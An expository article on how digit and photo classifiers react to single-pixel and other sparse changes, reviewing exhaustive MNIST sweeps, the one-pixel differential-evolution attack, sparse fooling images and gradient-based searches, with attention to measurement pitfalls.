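# How image classifiers react to a single changed pixel and other small unfamiliar changes

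## Digit images, the networks that read them, and what counts as a small change

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Since the early 2010s most strong classifiers have been neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples. Researchers usually judge a network by its accuracy, the share of test pictures it classifies correctly when none of them were used in training. This does not measure how the network responds to slightly altered pictures. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too faint for a person to notice could make accurate networks answer wrongly, and such failures have since become a field of study. One of the smallest cases is a single changed pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit. The pictures are tiny and the networks train in minutes, so one person can work through the whole case.

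### The MNIST digits

The standard digit images are those of MNIST, a set of 70,000 grey-scale digits made in 1994 or slightly earlier. LeCun, Cortes and Burges built it from scans collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as they describe in *THE MNIST DATABASE*. Some of the digits came from Census Bureau employees and others from high-school students, who wrote less neatly. NIST had meant the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two groups equally in both sets, so that training and test images would be of the same kind. They also made sure that no writer of the 60,000 training images had written any of the 10,000 test images.

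MNIST's creators scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, keeping its proportions, and meant to place its centre of mass at the centre of a 28 by 28 frame. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the lost processing code and found a rounding error in the last step that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. Training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test set.

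The NIST scans contained only pure black and pure white. Greys came in with the resizing, which gives a pixel an in-between value where the edge of a stroke covers part of it. The files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most users divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. On that scale, one row through the first "1" in the training set reads 0, 0.19, 0.87, 0.98, 0.98, 0.67, 0, according to a listing in UNSW's *Unsupervised Learning*, a set of university course notes. The stroke is bright inside, grey at its edges and black beyond them. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) sorted the pixel values of MNIST by brightness and found them concentrated in the darkest bin and the brightest. The darkest is by far the fuller: only 19% of the training values are above zero, by UNSW's count, which agrees with the average of 150 lit pixels per digit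 in *Sparse arrays of signatures for online character recognition* (2013). (LeCun and colleagues think of 0 as white paper and 255 as black ink. Much later work displays the digits the other way round, white on black, so that a black pixel has the value 0.)

Since a 20-pixel digit sits in a 28-pixel frame, much of the rim stays dark. The usually quoted number of pixels that are black in every training image is 67 of 784. This can be checked against a public notebook, *MNIST Digit Classification*, whose code discards every pixel whose value is constant over the 60,000 training images and fits a linear classifier to the rest. The classifier has 717 weights, one per remaining pixel, so 67 pixels were discarded. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 positions are black in all 70,000 training and test images, so only two of the 67 ever light up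 in the test set. The test score therefore gives no information about how a network would respond to a bright pixel at any of the other 65.

A digit with such a pixel lit is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that the process behind the training data would almost never produce it. The boundary is not sharp, because roughly 200 pixels beyond the 67 are nearly constant. The same notebook finds only 522 pixels whose brightness has a standard deviation above 10 grey levels on the scale to 255. The number of constant or nearly constant pixels is partly a peculiarity of MNIST. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) found significantly more of them in MNIST than in FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Results that depend on these pixels may carry over poorly to photographs, where every pixel varies.

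### Two kinds of network

A digit network takes in 784 numbers and outputs ten class scores, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score. The layers between input and output are made of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. Most current networks then apply the ReLU function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative results with zero, before passing the result on. Without a nonlinear function like this, each class score would just be a weighted sum of the 784 inputs plus a constant.

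In a fully connected network, each first-layer unit has a separate weight for every pixel, 784 in all. Drawing these weights as a 28-by-28 picture, as scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST* does, shows which parts of the image raise or lower the unit's activation. A first layer of 800 units has 627,200 weights, and a network of that size has an error rate of 1.6% in the list kept by LeCun and colleagues. Very small networks do worse. One with 20 hidden units in *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) classified 93.9% of the test images correctly.

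A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of the image. The one in *What made you do this?* (2018) is typical of networks its size. Its first layer has 32 filters, each with nine weights for a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, which makes 288 filter weights in all. A second layer applies 64 filters to the output of the first. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, and 128 fully connected units lead to the ten scores. This network classifies 99.1% of the test digits correctly. Its first layer applies the same weights to a pixel in the corner as to one in the middle of a stroke, whereas a fully connected network has separate weights for each pixel. Convolution removes this dependence on position only from the early layers, because the 128 units after the pooling step again have a separate weight for each position.

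Training starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent. To say what "improve" means, one first turns the ten scores $s_0, \dots, s_9$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

and then defines the loss on an image with true label $y$ as $L = -\log p_y$, which is near zero when the network gives the right digit nearly all the probability. One step of gradient descent takes a batch of training images, works out for every weight how the average loss would respond to a slight increase in that weight, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

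$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

The small number $\eta$ is the learning rate. In a fully connected network, the derivative on one image for the weight from pixel $i$ to first-layer unit $j$ is $x_i\, g_j$, where $x_i$ is the pixel's brightness and $g_j$ measures how the loss changes with the unit's weighted sum. A training run takes thousands of these weight updates, but MNIST is easy and most of the improvement comes early. The network in *RG inspired Machine Learning for lattice field theory* (2017), which had 196 hidden units, classified about 95% of test digits correctly after one pass through the training images and levelled off near 98% after ten passes.

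The margin is the score of the chosen class minus the score of the runner-up. For example, if a network scores an image 9.1 for "7", 6.4 for "2", and much lower for the other digits, the margin is 2.7, and "7" gets $e^{2.7}$, or about 15, times the probability of "2". A change to the image turns the answer into "2" only if it raises the score for "2" relative to the score for "7" by more than 2.7. Margins are useful for comparing images within one network, but they can be misleading when comparing networks, because doubling all the weights and constants of the last layer doubles every margin without changing any answer.

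### Three accuracies

"This network is 99% accurate" is an answer to one question, and people often take it as an answer to two others. Write $f(x)$ for the network's answer on image $x$, $y$ for the true label, and $S$ for some set of changes $\delta$, such as all the ways of flipping one pixel between black and white. Then there are three probabilities to keep apart:

- on fresh images of the same kind, $\Pr[f(x) = y]$;
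- under a random change, $\Pr[f(x+\delta) = y]$ with $\delta$ drawn at random from $S$;
- under the worst change, $\Pr[f(x+\delta) = y \text{ for every } \delta \in S]$.

For MNIST, the ordinary test score is a good estimate of a network's accuracy on new digits from the same source. Hundreds of publications have reported results on the same 10,000 test images and may have tuned their methods to them. To check whether this had made the scores misleading, Yadav and Bottou recovered 50,000 digits that LeCun and colleagues had prepared for the test set but never distributed. A variant of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, had an error of 0.82% (±0.2 points) on the usual test images and 1.08% (±0.1 points) on the recovered ones. Its accuracy was therefore slightly lower on the recovered digits, but still close to 99%.

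A test on only the first thousand test images uses the messier handwriting, which is harder to classify. Yadav and Bottou traced every test image to its writer and found that students wrote the first 5,001, while just 48 Census Bureau employees wrote the rest, which contribute little to the total error. LeCun and colleagues describe the halves the other way round, with the first 5,000 images as the cleaner and easier ones.

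A network's accuracy can be much lower under the worst single-pixel change than under a random one. For example, a network might classify 99% of clean digits correctly but have, for each of those digits, exactly one pixel among the 784 whose flip makes it answer wrongly. A random flip has a 1 in 784 chance of hitting that pixel, so accuracy under a random flip is still about 98.9%, while accuracy under the worst flip is zero. The random figure is the relevant one for dust on a scanner, which lands more or less at random, and the worst-case figure is more relevant when someone chooses which pixel to change to get a cheque misread.

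### Measuring the size of a change

To speak of the worst *small* change one needs a measure of size, and there are three in common use. For two images $x$ and $x'$:

- the L0 distance is the number of pixels in which they differ, whatever the size of each difference;
- the L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}$;
- the L-infinity distance is the largest difference at any one pixel, $\max_i |x_i - x'_i|$.

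Changing one black pixel to fully white gives an L0 distance of 1, the smallest any change can have. The L-infinity distance is also 1, which is the largest possible when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The L2 distance is 1 too, which is modest compared with the maximum of $\sqrt{784} = 28$.

Some other changes look quite different on the three scales. Most of Yadav and Bottou's reconstructed digits differ from the originals by at most one grey level at any pixel, and the median L2 distance is 8.7 on the scale to 255. An image with both of those values has about 76 changed pixels, each off by an invisible amount. Sliding a whole digit sideways by one pixel, by contrast, can change individual pixels by a large amount. The table's figures for this shift assume a "1" that is 20 rows tall and has the cross-section from UNSW's listing in every row.

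| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel altered by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Typical reconstructed digit (Yadav and Bottou) | about 76 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| A "1" moved sideways by one pixel | about 100 | about 4.6 | about 0.7 |

The sideways move is the largest change in the table by L2, but a person would barely notice it. None of the three distances measures how different two images look to a person. They are popular because they are easy to compute and reason about.

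The choice of measure also determines which changes a result covers. A proof that a network's answer on an image stays the same under every change of up to 0.3 in L-infinity covers changes with an L2 distance as large as 8.4, but it doesn't cover any flip of a single pixel from black to white. A proof for all changes of up to 1 in L2 would cover every such flip.

### When a reaction is a mistake

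Sensitivity is how much a network's output changes when its input changes. Invariance means giving the same output when the input changes in a particular way. Neither is good or bad in itself. Both depend on whether one measures the scores or the final answer, because a bright pixel may remove most of the top score's lead over the second without changing the answer.

Judging whether a network reacts correctly requires a reference outside the network, and for digits the natural reference is a human labeller. Let $h(x)$ be the digit a person reads in image $x$, and suppose the network's answer $f(x)$ is the same. When $x$ is changed to $x'$, the network can make two kinds of error. It can change its answer although the person still reads the same digit, so that $h(x') = h(x)$ but $f(x') \neq f(x)$. It can also keep its answer when the person reads a different digit, so that $h(x') \neq h(x)$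 but $f(x') = f(x)$. This second error is called excessive invariance. For example, closing the open top of a "4" with a few white pixels turns it into a "9", so a network that still answers "4" is wrong.

Changing one of a digit image's 784 pixels hardly ever changes which digit a person reads. A one-pixel test can therefore detect a network that is too sensitive to small changes, but it almost never detects one that ignores changes it should respond to. For example, a program that outputs "3" for every image passes the test perfectly, with an accuracy of about 10%.

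Human judgment is an imperfect reference. Some MNIST digits are so badly written that people disagree about them before any pixel is changed, so it makes little sense to ask whether a change to them "matters". People can also give answers that the network can't. A person shown a "7" with a white dot in the corner can call it a seven with a speck of dirt on it, but the network must divide all its probability among its ten outputs.

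## Changing every pixel in turn: how to run the test and read the result

MNIST images are small enough that you can try changing every pixel to see which changes fool a digit network. You first run a trained network on the 10,000 test images, keeping its weights fixed throughout, and set aside the images it gets wrong. You then turn the first of the 784 pixels white in every remaining image, run the network again, and record which answers changed. After restoring that pixel, you do the same for each of the other positions, then repeat the whole round with black and then with greys in between. It helps to store the new answer and the new margin each time, because the margins show which images nearly changed class.

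One round with white takes up to 784 × 10,000 = 7.84 million runs of the network. The black round takes only about 1.5 million, because a typical digit has about 150 lit pixels and blackening a black pixel does nothing. Trying all 255 alternative grey levels at every position takes about 2 billion runs. Nam and Kil (2023) did this in *AESOP* on a desktop computer with a graphics card in 15 to 18 seconds per image, or about two days for the test set. At that speed, a white round would take about ten to twelve minutes. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has over 800 billion combinations of position and colour, so researchers use search methods that try only a tiny fraction of them.

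Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, test only black and white at each position, which takes 1,568 altered images per digit but can miss pixels that change the answer only at some grey. In a ReLU network, each score is a piecewise linear function of one pixel's brightness, so the correct digit's lead can fall below zero at some grey and recover before white. Nam and Kil found that 95% of vulnerable positions changed the answer over at least ten consecutive grey levels. When they tested only every tenth level and skipped the outer edge of the frame, they still found 214 of one network's 216 vulnerable images, in about a tenth of the time.

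### Three figures from one sweep

Let $N$ be the number of test images that the network classifies correctly, and let $F(x,p)$ be 1 if turning pixel $p$ of image $x$ white changes the answer, and 0 if it doesn't. The sweep fills a table of $N$ rows and 784 columns with these ones and zeros. There are three useful ways to condense it:

- the pair share, $\frac{1}{784N}\sum_x\sum_p F(x,p)$, is the fraction of image-pixel pairs that flip;
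- the image share, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \max_p F(x,p)$, is the fraction of images that are vulnerable, meaning that they have at least one flipping pixel;
- the position map, $m(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x F(x,p)$, gives the accuracy lost at each position and can be drawn as a 28-by-28 picture.

The pair share measures the damage from a random pixel change, and the image share measures the damage from the worst change for each image. The image share can range from equal to the pair share to 784 times as large. The map also shows whether the vulnerable pixels lie at the same positions across images, which neither share does. Suppose 1% of the images are vulnerable, each through a single pixel. If those pixels all lie at the same position, accuracy there drops by one percentage point. If they are scattered over the frame, accuracy barely drops at any position.

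The image share can be much larger than the pair share. In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a very small fully connected network, with three hidden layers of ten units and an accuracy of 92%. They took one training image of each digit and, for each of the 784 pixels, used a constraint solver to look for a legal brightness that would change the answer. The solver found at least one such pixel in all ten images (an image share of 100%), but only 126 of the 7,840 image-pixel pairs could change the answer (a pair share of 1.6%). The "7" had 47 such pixels, while the "2", the "3" and the "6" had one each. These counts are minimums, because the solver considered only changes that leave the same hidden units switched on. Ten images are also too few to give a reliable rate for the network.

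Testing a random sample of pixels can estimate the pair share but not the image share. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, drew half as many random positions as each image has pixels, with repeats allowed. For a 28-by-28 image, the probability that all 392 draws miss a particular pixel is $(1 - 1/784)^{392} \approx 0.61$, so the test would usually find no vulnerable pixel in an image that has just one.

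### A white pixel on 10,000 digits

Trencseni (2019), in *MNIST pixel attacks with Pytorch*, ran the white round on a convolutional network and published the code on the blog Bytepawn. *Solving MNIST with Pytorch and SKL* (Trencseni, 2019) describes the network, an example that comes with the programming library PyTorch. The network has a layer of 20 filters of 5 by 5 pixels and a layer of 50, each followed by pooling, then 500 fully connected units and the ten scores. It classified 9,890 of the 10,000 clean test digits correctly (98.9%). Of those 9,890, 69 were vulnerable to a white pixel, an image share of 0.7%. Accuracy under the worst white pixel was 98.2%.

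Trencseni found vulnerable images at most positions, "but it's always the same images". This puts rough limits on the pair share. If more than half of the 784 positions have at least one flip, there are at least 393 flips, and the 69 vulnerable images can produce at most 69 × 784 = 54,096. The pair share is then between about 0.005% and 0.7%.

One of the 69 is test image 3,906, from the messier half of the test set. It shows a "1", but the network classifies it as a "3" when the ninth pixel of the top row turns white. Digits rarely reach that row, so training does little to shape how the network responds to a bright pixel there.

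Subtracting the clean errors changes the result a great deal. If Trencseni had counted every wrong answer during the sweep, the 110 digits that the network misread from the start would have raised the total from 69 to as many as 179. The share of image-pixel pairs counted as flips would be distorted even more. If those 110 images were wrong at all 784 positions, they would add 86,240 false flips, more than the 69 vulnerable images could produce together. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan leave such images out, and *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) also counts a success only when the network classified the original image correctly.

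Input scaling can also cause errors in a sweep. Before an image enters this network, the code subtracts the mean of MNIST's pixel values, 0.1307, from every pixel and divides the result by their standard deviation, 0.3081. Black becomes −0.42 and white becomes 2.82. Trencseni set the pixel to 1.0 before this step, so the network received a true white. Setting it to 1.0 afterwards tests a mid-grey, equivalent to 0.44 on the original scale, and will probably find too few vulnerable images.

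It is also easy to set a pixel outside the legal range. In a separate experiment, Trencseni set randomly placed pixels to 5.0, five times the legal maximum, which becomes 15.8 after scaling. With 20 such pixels, accuracy fell to about 50%. Trencseni attributes this to ReLU having no upper limit, so an enormous input can carry through to the scores. That is a real property of the network, but no ordinary image file can contain such a pixel, so the 50% is not the accuracy with 20 white pixels. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan found a similarly large effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Almost 80% of randomly chosen pixels changed the answer when they set the scaled values to a magnitude of 100. They note that some of their values are out of range.

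### All 256 grey levels

Exhaustive searches are rare in the literature. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examines 32 studies and lists exhaustive search for only two. One of these, by Nam and Kil, covers all 10,000 MNIST test images and all grey levels for three convolutional networks.

Nam and Kil compared each new answer with the network's own first answer, and not with the true label. Their counts can therefore include digits that the network misread to begin with. Subtracting all of a network's clean errors gives the lowest possible number of vulnerable images among those it had read correctly:

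| Convolutional layers | Clean accuracy | Clean errors | Images whose answer changed | Vulnerable among correctly read images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, with 3-by-3 filters | 99.78% | 22 | 216 | 194 to 216 |
| 5, with 5-by-5 filters | 99.73% | 27 | 102 | 75 to 102 |
| 4, with 7-by-7 filters | 99.67% | 33 | 96 | 63 to 96 |

The true numbers are probably towards the lower ends of the ranges, since a misread digit tends to have a small margin and its label flips easily. Even so, the most accurate of the three networks has about twice as many vulnerable images as either of the others.

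Trencseni was puzzled by the gap between the results on digits and those of an earlier study, which found about 75% of CIFAR-10 images vulnerable to a one-pixel change. Trencseni suggested that digits might be easier to classify, or that trying other pixel values would turn up more failures. Nam and Kil did try the other values and still found at most 2.2% of images vulnerable. The networks differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but the grey values Trencseni didn't try are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

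Nam and Kil counted 3,949 vulnerable image-pixel pairs but do not state which network or networks the count covers. If it covers just one, 0.05% of all pairs were vulnerable. Nearly 95% of the vulnerable pixels had a vulnerable neighbour, which Nam and Kil attribute to convolutional filters processing adjacent pixels together. The vulnerable pixels were also concentrated in the middle of the image. The central 12 by 12 pixel block makes up 18% of the image but held 43.5% of them, while the outermost ring makes up 14% and held only 1.8%. Trencseni's "1" with a white pixel on the border is therefore not typical of where these networks fail.

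### Straight lines instead of digits

When a classifier misreads a digit, the digit may have been ambiguous or unlike anything in the training set. Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018) ruled out both possibilities by inventing a much simpler task in *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, the other exhaustive study in Morshed and colleagues' list. Each image shows one straight line through the centre, representing a surgical instrument, and every pixel is either black or white. The correct answer is "class 1" if the line's angle is between 0° and 40°, and "class 0" otherwise.

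They generated every distinct image this recipe allows, for five image sizes and three angle steps. The smallest of the 15 sets has 170 images of 16 by 16 pixels, and the largest has 10,998 images of 80 by 80. They trained five small convolutional networks on each set, 75 in total, and every network classified every image correctly. There was no test set because no other images existed to test on. Then they flipped each pixel of each image in turn. Each pixel has only two possible values, so this covers every one-pixel change. For the largest set, it takes 70 million runs per network.

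All 75 networks were vulnerable. The failures occurred only for lines close to 0° or 40°, where the correct answer switches, and they were rarer in larger images. (The published plot of failures by angle has a wrong label on its vertical axis, which Kügler and colleagues later corrected.) Most of the damaging pixels were too far from the line to make its angle harder to judge.

So a network can classify every image of the intended kind correctly and still misclassify an image that differs from one of them in a single irrelevant pixel. More training images of the same kind could not have helped, since there were none left to add. The concentration near 0° and 40° also fits Trencseni's observation that the same few digits kept failing. An image close to the border between two classes probably has a small margin, so changing any one of many different pixels may be enough to overcome it.

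Findings about where the damaging pixels lie are harder to apply to digits. In the small network that Gopinath and colleagues studied, the vulnerable pixels were on the digit's stroke or very close to it. The network and task were different, and the solver searched only for changes that keep the same units switched on, so it may have missed other vulnerable pixels. Any of these differences could explain the result.

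### Other images and other training runs

The picture of a "1" that becomes a "3" because of one dot on the border proves that such a failure exists, but a reader who sees it alone could easily take it as typical. In the same sweep, the classifier's answer stayed the same for 9,821 of the 9,890 digits it had read correctly, whichever pixel turned white. A striking example is best printed next to the share of images that a single pixel can flip and the number of pixels that flip the image shown.

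The count of 69 is exact for one set of weights, but another network of the same design could give a different count, because starting training from a different random seed produces different weights. Trencseni's two posts probably describe separate training runs of the same design, since the earlier one reports 99.12% accuracy, or 88 errors, and the network in the sweep made 110. Nobody knows how much the count of 69 would have differed between them.

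Nam and Kil's comparison has the same problem. It uses only one network of each design, so we can't tell whether the ten-layer network had twice as many vulnerable images because of its layers or its seed. Kügler and colleagues averaged over five networks per setting, which is better, but an average doesn't show how much the five differ. For MNIST, it would take only an afternoon to train ten networks from different seeds, run the white round on each, and report the lowest and highest image share along with the average.

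## Searching for the most damaging pixel

Even a small colour photograph allows too many one-pixel changes to try them all. Each pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, which allow 16.8 million possible colours. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, so it allows about 17 billion changes. Checking them all at the speed Nam and Kil reached on digits would take about two weeks per image. A search tries far fewer changes, so failing to find a damaging pixel doesn't prove that none exists.

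### Evolving a pixel

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) introduced the search that most later studies build on or compare against. The search represents a one-pixel change as five numbers, two for position and three for colour. It looks for damaging values using differential evolution, a general-purpose method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it by combining them. It needs the network's output probabilities for each altered image but not the network's weights, so it also works when an attacker can only query the network.

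The search starts from 400 candidates with random positions and colours. In each generation, every candidate $x_i$ gets one challenger,

$$v_i = x_{r1} + 0.5\,(x_{r2} - x_{r3}),$$

where $x_{r1}$, $x_{r2}$ and $x_{r3}$ are three different candidates drawn at random. Suppose they are (10, 12, 200, 40, 30), (20, 8, 250, 100, 10) and (14, 16, 150, 20, 50). Half the difference between the last two is (3, −4, 50, 40, −20), so the challenger is (13, 8, 250, 80, 10), a bright red pixel at column 13, row 8.

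When the image shows a dog and the target class is "cat", the search next puts the challenger's pixel into the clean image and reads the classifier's probability for "cat". If this is higher than the probability candidate $x_i$ reached, say 12% against 9%, the challenger replaces $x_i$. Otherwise $x_i$ stays. After 400 such comparisons, the next generation begins. The search ends after 100 generations, or earlier if the probability of "cat" passes 90%.

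The step size shrinks automatically as the candidates converge. At first they are spread across the image, so the differences between them are large and the challengers land far from existing candidates. Once many candidates have gathered around one promising spot, the differences are small and new challengers differ only slightly in position and colour. These small steps help only if pixels near a damaging one tend to be damaging too.

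(Anyone programming this should use the formula from the last version of the study. An earlier version by Su and colleagues has a plus sign inside the brackets, which would double the coordinates and colours on average and put many challengers outside the image.)

### Results on photographs

The reported results also changed between versions. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* repeats the earlier success rate of 70.97% and average confidence of 97.47% in the wrong class. In the last version, from 2019, the success rate is only slightly lower, at 67.97%, but the average confidence is much lower, at 74.03%.

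Su and colleagues trained three convolutional networks with accuracies of 83% to 87% and drew 500 test images for each. They ran nine searches per image, one for each wrong class, and counted the image as vulnerable if any of them succeeded. The images came from a version of the CIFAR-10 test set on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. This version has 300,000 images, including rotated, blurred and clipped ones and some with random bad pixels. The sample also included images that the networks misread, with the network's own answer standing in for the true label. Su and colleagues later repeated the test on the original CIFAR-10 test set, using only correctly classified images:

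| Network | Kaggle: images flipped | Kaggle: confidence in wrong class | Original: images flipped | Original: confidence in wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 79.4% | 22.6% | 56.6% |
| Network in Network | 71.7% | 75.0% | 35.2% | 60.1% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 67.7% | 31.4% | 53.6% |

The rates on the original images are at most half those on the Kaggle images. The likely causes are the defects in the Kaggle images, which probably made the networks less sure to begin with, and changes to the networks, which Su and colleagues retrained and slightly modified between the two experiments. Running nine searches per image doesn't explain the gap, because on the original set the results differed by about three percentage points at most between nine searches and a single search with no particular target class. If the stated accuracies hold for the Kaggle images,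 misread images can't explain most of the gap either. Even if every misread image flipped, more than half of the correctly read ones must have flipped as well. For clean photographs, 23% to 35% is a better estimate than the often-quoted 68%.

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, in 1,000 classes. Su and colleagues tested AlexNet, a 2012 network with 57% accuracy, on 105 ImageNet pictures scaled to 227 by 227 pixels. Changing one pixel altered the predicted class for 16.04% of them, or about 17 pictures. With so few pictures, the true rate could be from about 10% to 24%. The search ran for no more generations than on CIFAR-10, although each picture had 50 times as many pixels to try, so a longer search might have succeeded on more pictures. The average confidence in the wrong class was only 22.91%. Here the search lowered the probability of the right class without raising that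 of any particular wrong class.

These results are for networks from 2017 to 2019. Still, 23% is ten times the highest share Nam and Kil found in an exhaustive test on digits. Accuracy probably explains part of the difference, since a network that misreads 15% of its test images must have many more with small margins. In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, a follow-up on CIFAR-10, Vargas and Su changed the classification of 59% of images for LeNet, a small early network, but 33% for ResNet, a much deeper and more accurate one.

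It isn't clear how much the evolutionary search contributes. Su and colleagues compared it with changing random pixels to random colours, which changed the predicted class of 50%, 42% and 16% of the Kaggle images for the three networks. But they describe this random search as 100 tries per image in one place and as 80,000 in another. If 100 is right, damaging pixels are very common in these images, and the evolutionary search had far more tries, since its successful searches took 12,400 to 20,000 network runs on average. A non-random alternative is to try every position with the eight colours in which red, green and blue are each either off or at full strength. This would take 8,192 runs, but it would miss pixels that change the prediction only at in-between colours.

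The pixel's red, green and blue values changed by 123 to 145 levels out of 255 on average, so a person looking closely could often spot the difference. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) made the change less visible by altering five pixels by about 19 levels each.

### Following one pixel through the layers

A convolutional layer outputs one grid of numbers for each of its filters, called a feature map. To see how one pixel out of 1,024 can change the answer, Vargas and Su ran the clean and the altered image through the same ResNet and compared the feature maps layer by layer. At each grid position $(a,b)$ of layer $l$ they took the largest difference over all filters $k$,

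$$P_l(a,b) = \max_k \left| F_{l,k}(a,b) - F'_{l,k}(a,b) \right|,$$

where $F$ is the feature map for the clean image and $F'$ the one for the altered image. They call the result a propagation map. It shows how far the pixel's effect has spread by that layer and how strong it is.

In a successful case, the effect starts as a small spot and grows until it strongly alters more than a quarter of the last feature map. Some spreading is unavoidable because a 3 by 3 filter passes the effect to neighbouring positions, so ten such layers can carry it ten positions in every direction. But the effect needn't fade as it spreads, and in places the difference comes close to the largest value in the original feature map.

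Vargas and Su also show three pixel changes that didn't change the network's answer. In one, the effect had almost vanished by the last layer. In another, it was as strong as in the successful case, and the network's confidence fell from 99% to 52%. In the third, it was similarly strong, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. Averaged over many images, the effect was about as strong for unsuccessful pixels as for successful ones. A strong effect is therefore not enough to change the answer. It has to raise a wrong class's score relative to the right class's by more than the right class's original lead, and a propagation map doesn't show which classes gain.

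Vargas and Su also tested whether the exact position matters. They took each successful change and applied it to a different pixel of the same image:

| Where they applied the same change | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| One of the eight adjacent pixels, at random | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Any pixel, at random | 4.9% | 3.1% |

A neighbouring pixel worked about a third of the time, seven to ten times as often as a random one. Differential evolution needs this pattern to close in on a good position. The pattern also fits Nam and Kil's finding that nearly 95% of vulnerable pixels in digits had a vulnerable neighbour. If each of eight neighbours independently works a third of the time, at least one works 96% of the time. Neighbouring pixels are surely not independent, and the images differ, so the close match is partly luck.

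Vargas and Su conclude that the weak point is a receptive field, the patch of the image that feeds into a given unit, rather than a single pixel or unit. They note that two very different networks gave nearly the same rate for neighbouring pixels. Their conclusion is plausible, but both networks are convolutional. Moving a coloured dot by one pixel also hardly changes the picture, so any reasonably smooth classifier would treat the two versions alike. Running the same test on a fully connected network, which has no small filters, would help distinguish these explanations.

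### A few pixels on a plain background

In *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) started the same kind of search from an image of a single colour. They used differential evolution to place a few pixels on it that would maximise the probability of a chosen class, and called the results sparse fooling images. A VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 gave an all-black image a 0% probability of being a "plane". Adding one pixel raised this to 87% on average, and five pixels were enough to reach 99% for each of the ten classes.

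The result depends heavily on the background colour. On a blue background, the search never found an image that the same network classified as "car", even with 125 pixels. Kumano and colleagues attribute this to the search, because a different method that used the network's internal features produced blue images classified as "car", though with more pixels. Five pixels mostly failed against a ResNet trained on ImageNet, but a much longer search found an image with ten pixels on a grey background that the network classified as "centipede" with 91% confidence.

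The network's error here is in its confidence rather than its choice of class, since it has to pick a class even when a person would see no plane or digit.

Confidence can climb this fast even in a linear classifier with two classes. Let $\delta_i$ be the weight of pixel $i$ for the desired class minus its weight for the other. On a black background, only the lit pixels contribute to the scores, so $k$ white pixels can give the desired class a probability of at least $M$ if

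$$\ln\frac{M}{1-M} \;\le\; \text{the sum of the } k \text{ largest positive } \delta_i .$$

For 99%, the required sum is 4.6, so five pixels with weight differences of 0.92 each are enough. For 99.9%, it rises only to 6.9, because the required sum grows with the logarithm of the odds, while each further pixel adds its full weight difference. Kumano and colleagues derive similar conditions for networks with one hidden layer.

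On MNIST they compared several designs, all with accuracies of 98% or 99%. They generated ten images with five altered pixels for each digit and background and kept the most successful. The table counts the digits, out of ten, for which the confidence reached at least 90%:

| Network | Black background | Grey | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Convolutional, with max pooling | 10 | 10 | 8 |
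| Convolutional, without pooling | 10 | 1 | 2 |

Kumano and colleagues conclude that max pooling is the cause, because it records that a feature is present but discards its exact position. The grey and white columns support this, but removing the pooling made no difference on black, the normal background of MNIST. They also tested a capsule network, which is designed to keep track of how parts fit together. Its confidence in a fooling image never exceeded 21%, but its average confidence on real digits was only 20%, so the low figure does not show strong resistance.

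### Searches that use the gradient

Differential evolution learns about the network only by trying things. Someone who has the weights can also compute the gradient, which tells how each score would respond to a slight change in each pixel. The difficulty is that the number of changed pixels is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient of its own. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *$\sigma$-zero*, replace the count with a smooth stand-in,

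$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001,$$

where $\delta_i$ is now the change to input value $i$. An unchanged value adds 0 and a value changed by 0.5 adds 0.996, so the sum is close to the true count. Gradient descent can then work on fooling the network and on reducing the number of changes at the same time. After each step, the method cancels all changes below a threshold. It raises the threshold while the image still fools the network and lowers it when the image stops doing so.

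Cinà and colleagues compared this search with 11 others on 18 networks, two of them trained on MNIST, and report that it fooled more images with fewer changes. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained $\ell_0$-sparse optimization problems* (2025) compares three searches on one small convolutional digit network, using the same 100 images. The best search changed about 11 pixels on average, and the others changed about 17 and 29. The weakest search therefore makes the network look nearly three times as robust as the best one does. Each count is an upper limit on the number of pixels needed, and a better search may lower it.

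Changing one pixel is unlikely to alter which digit a person reads, but changing a dozen well-placed pixels might, so someone should look at the altered digits before calling the new answers errors.

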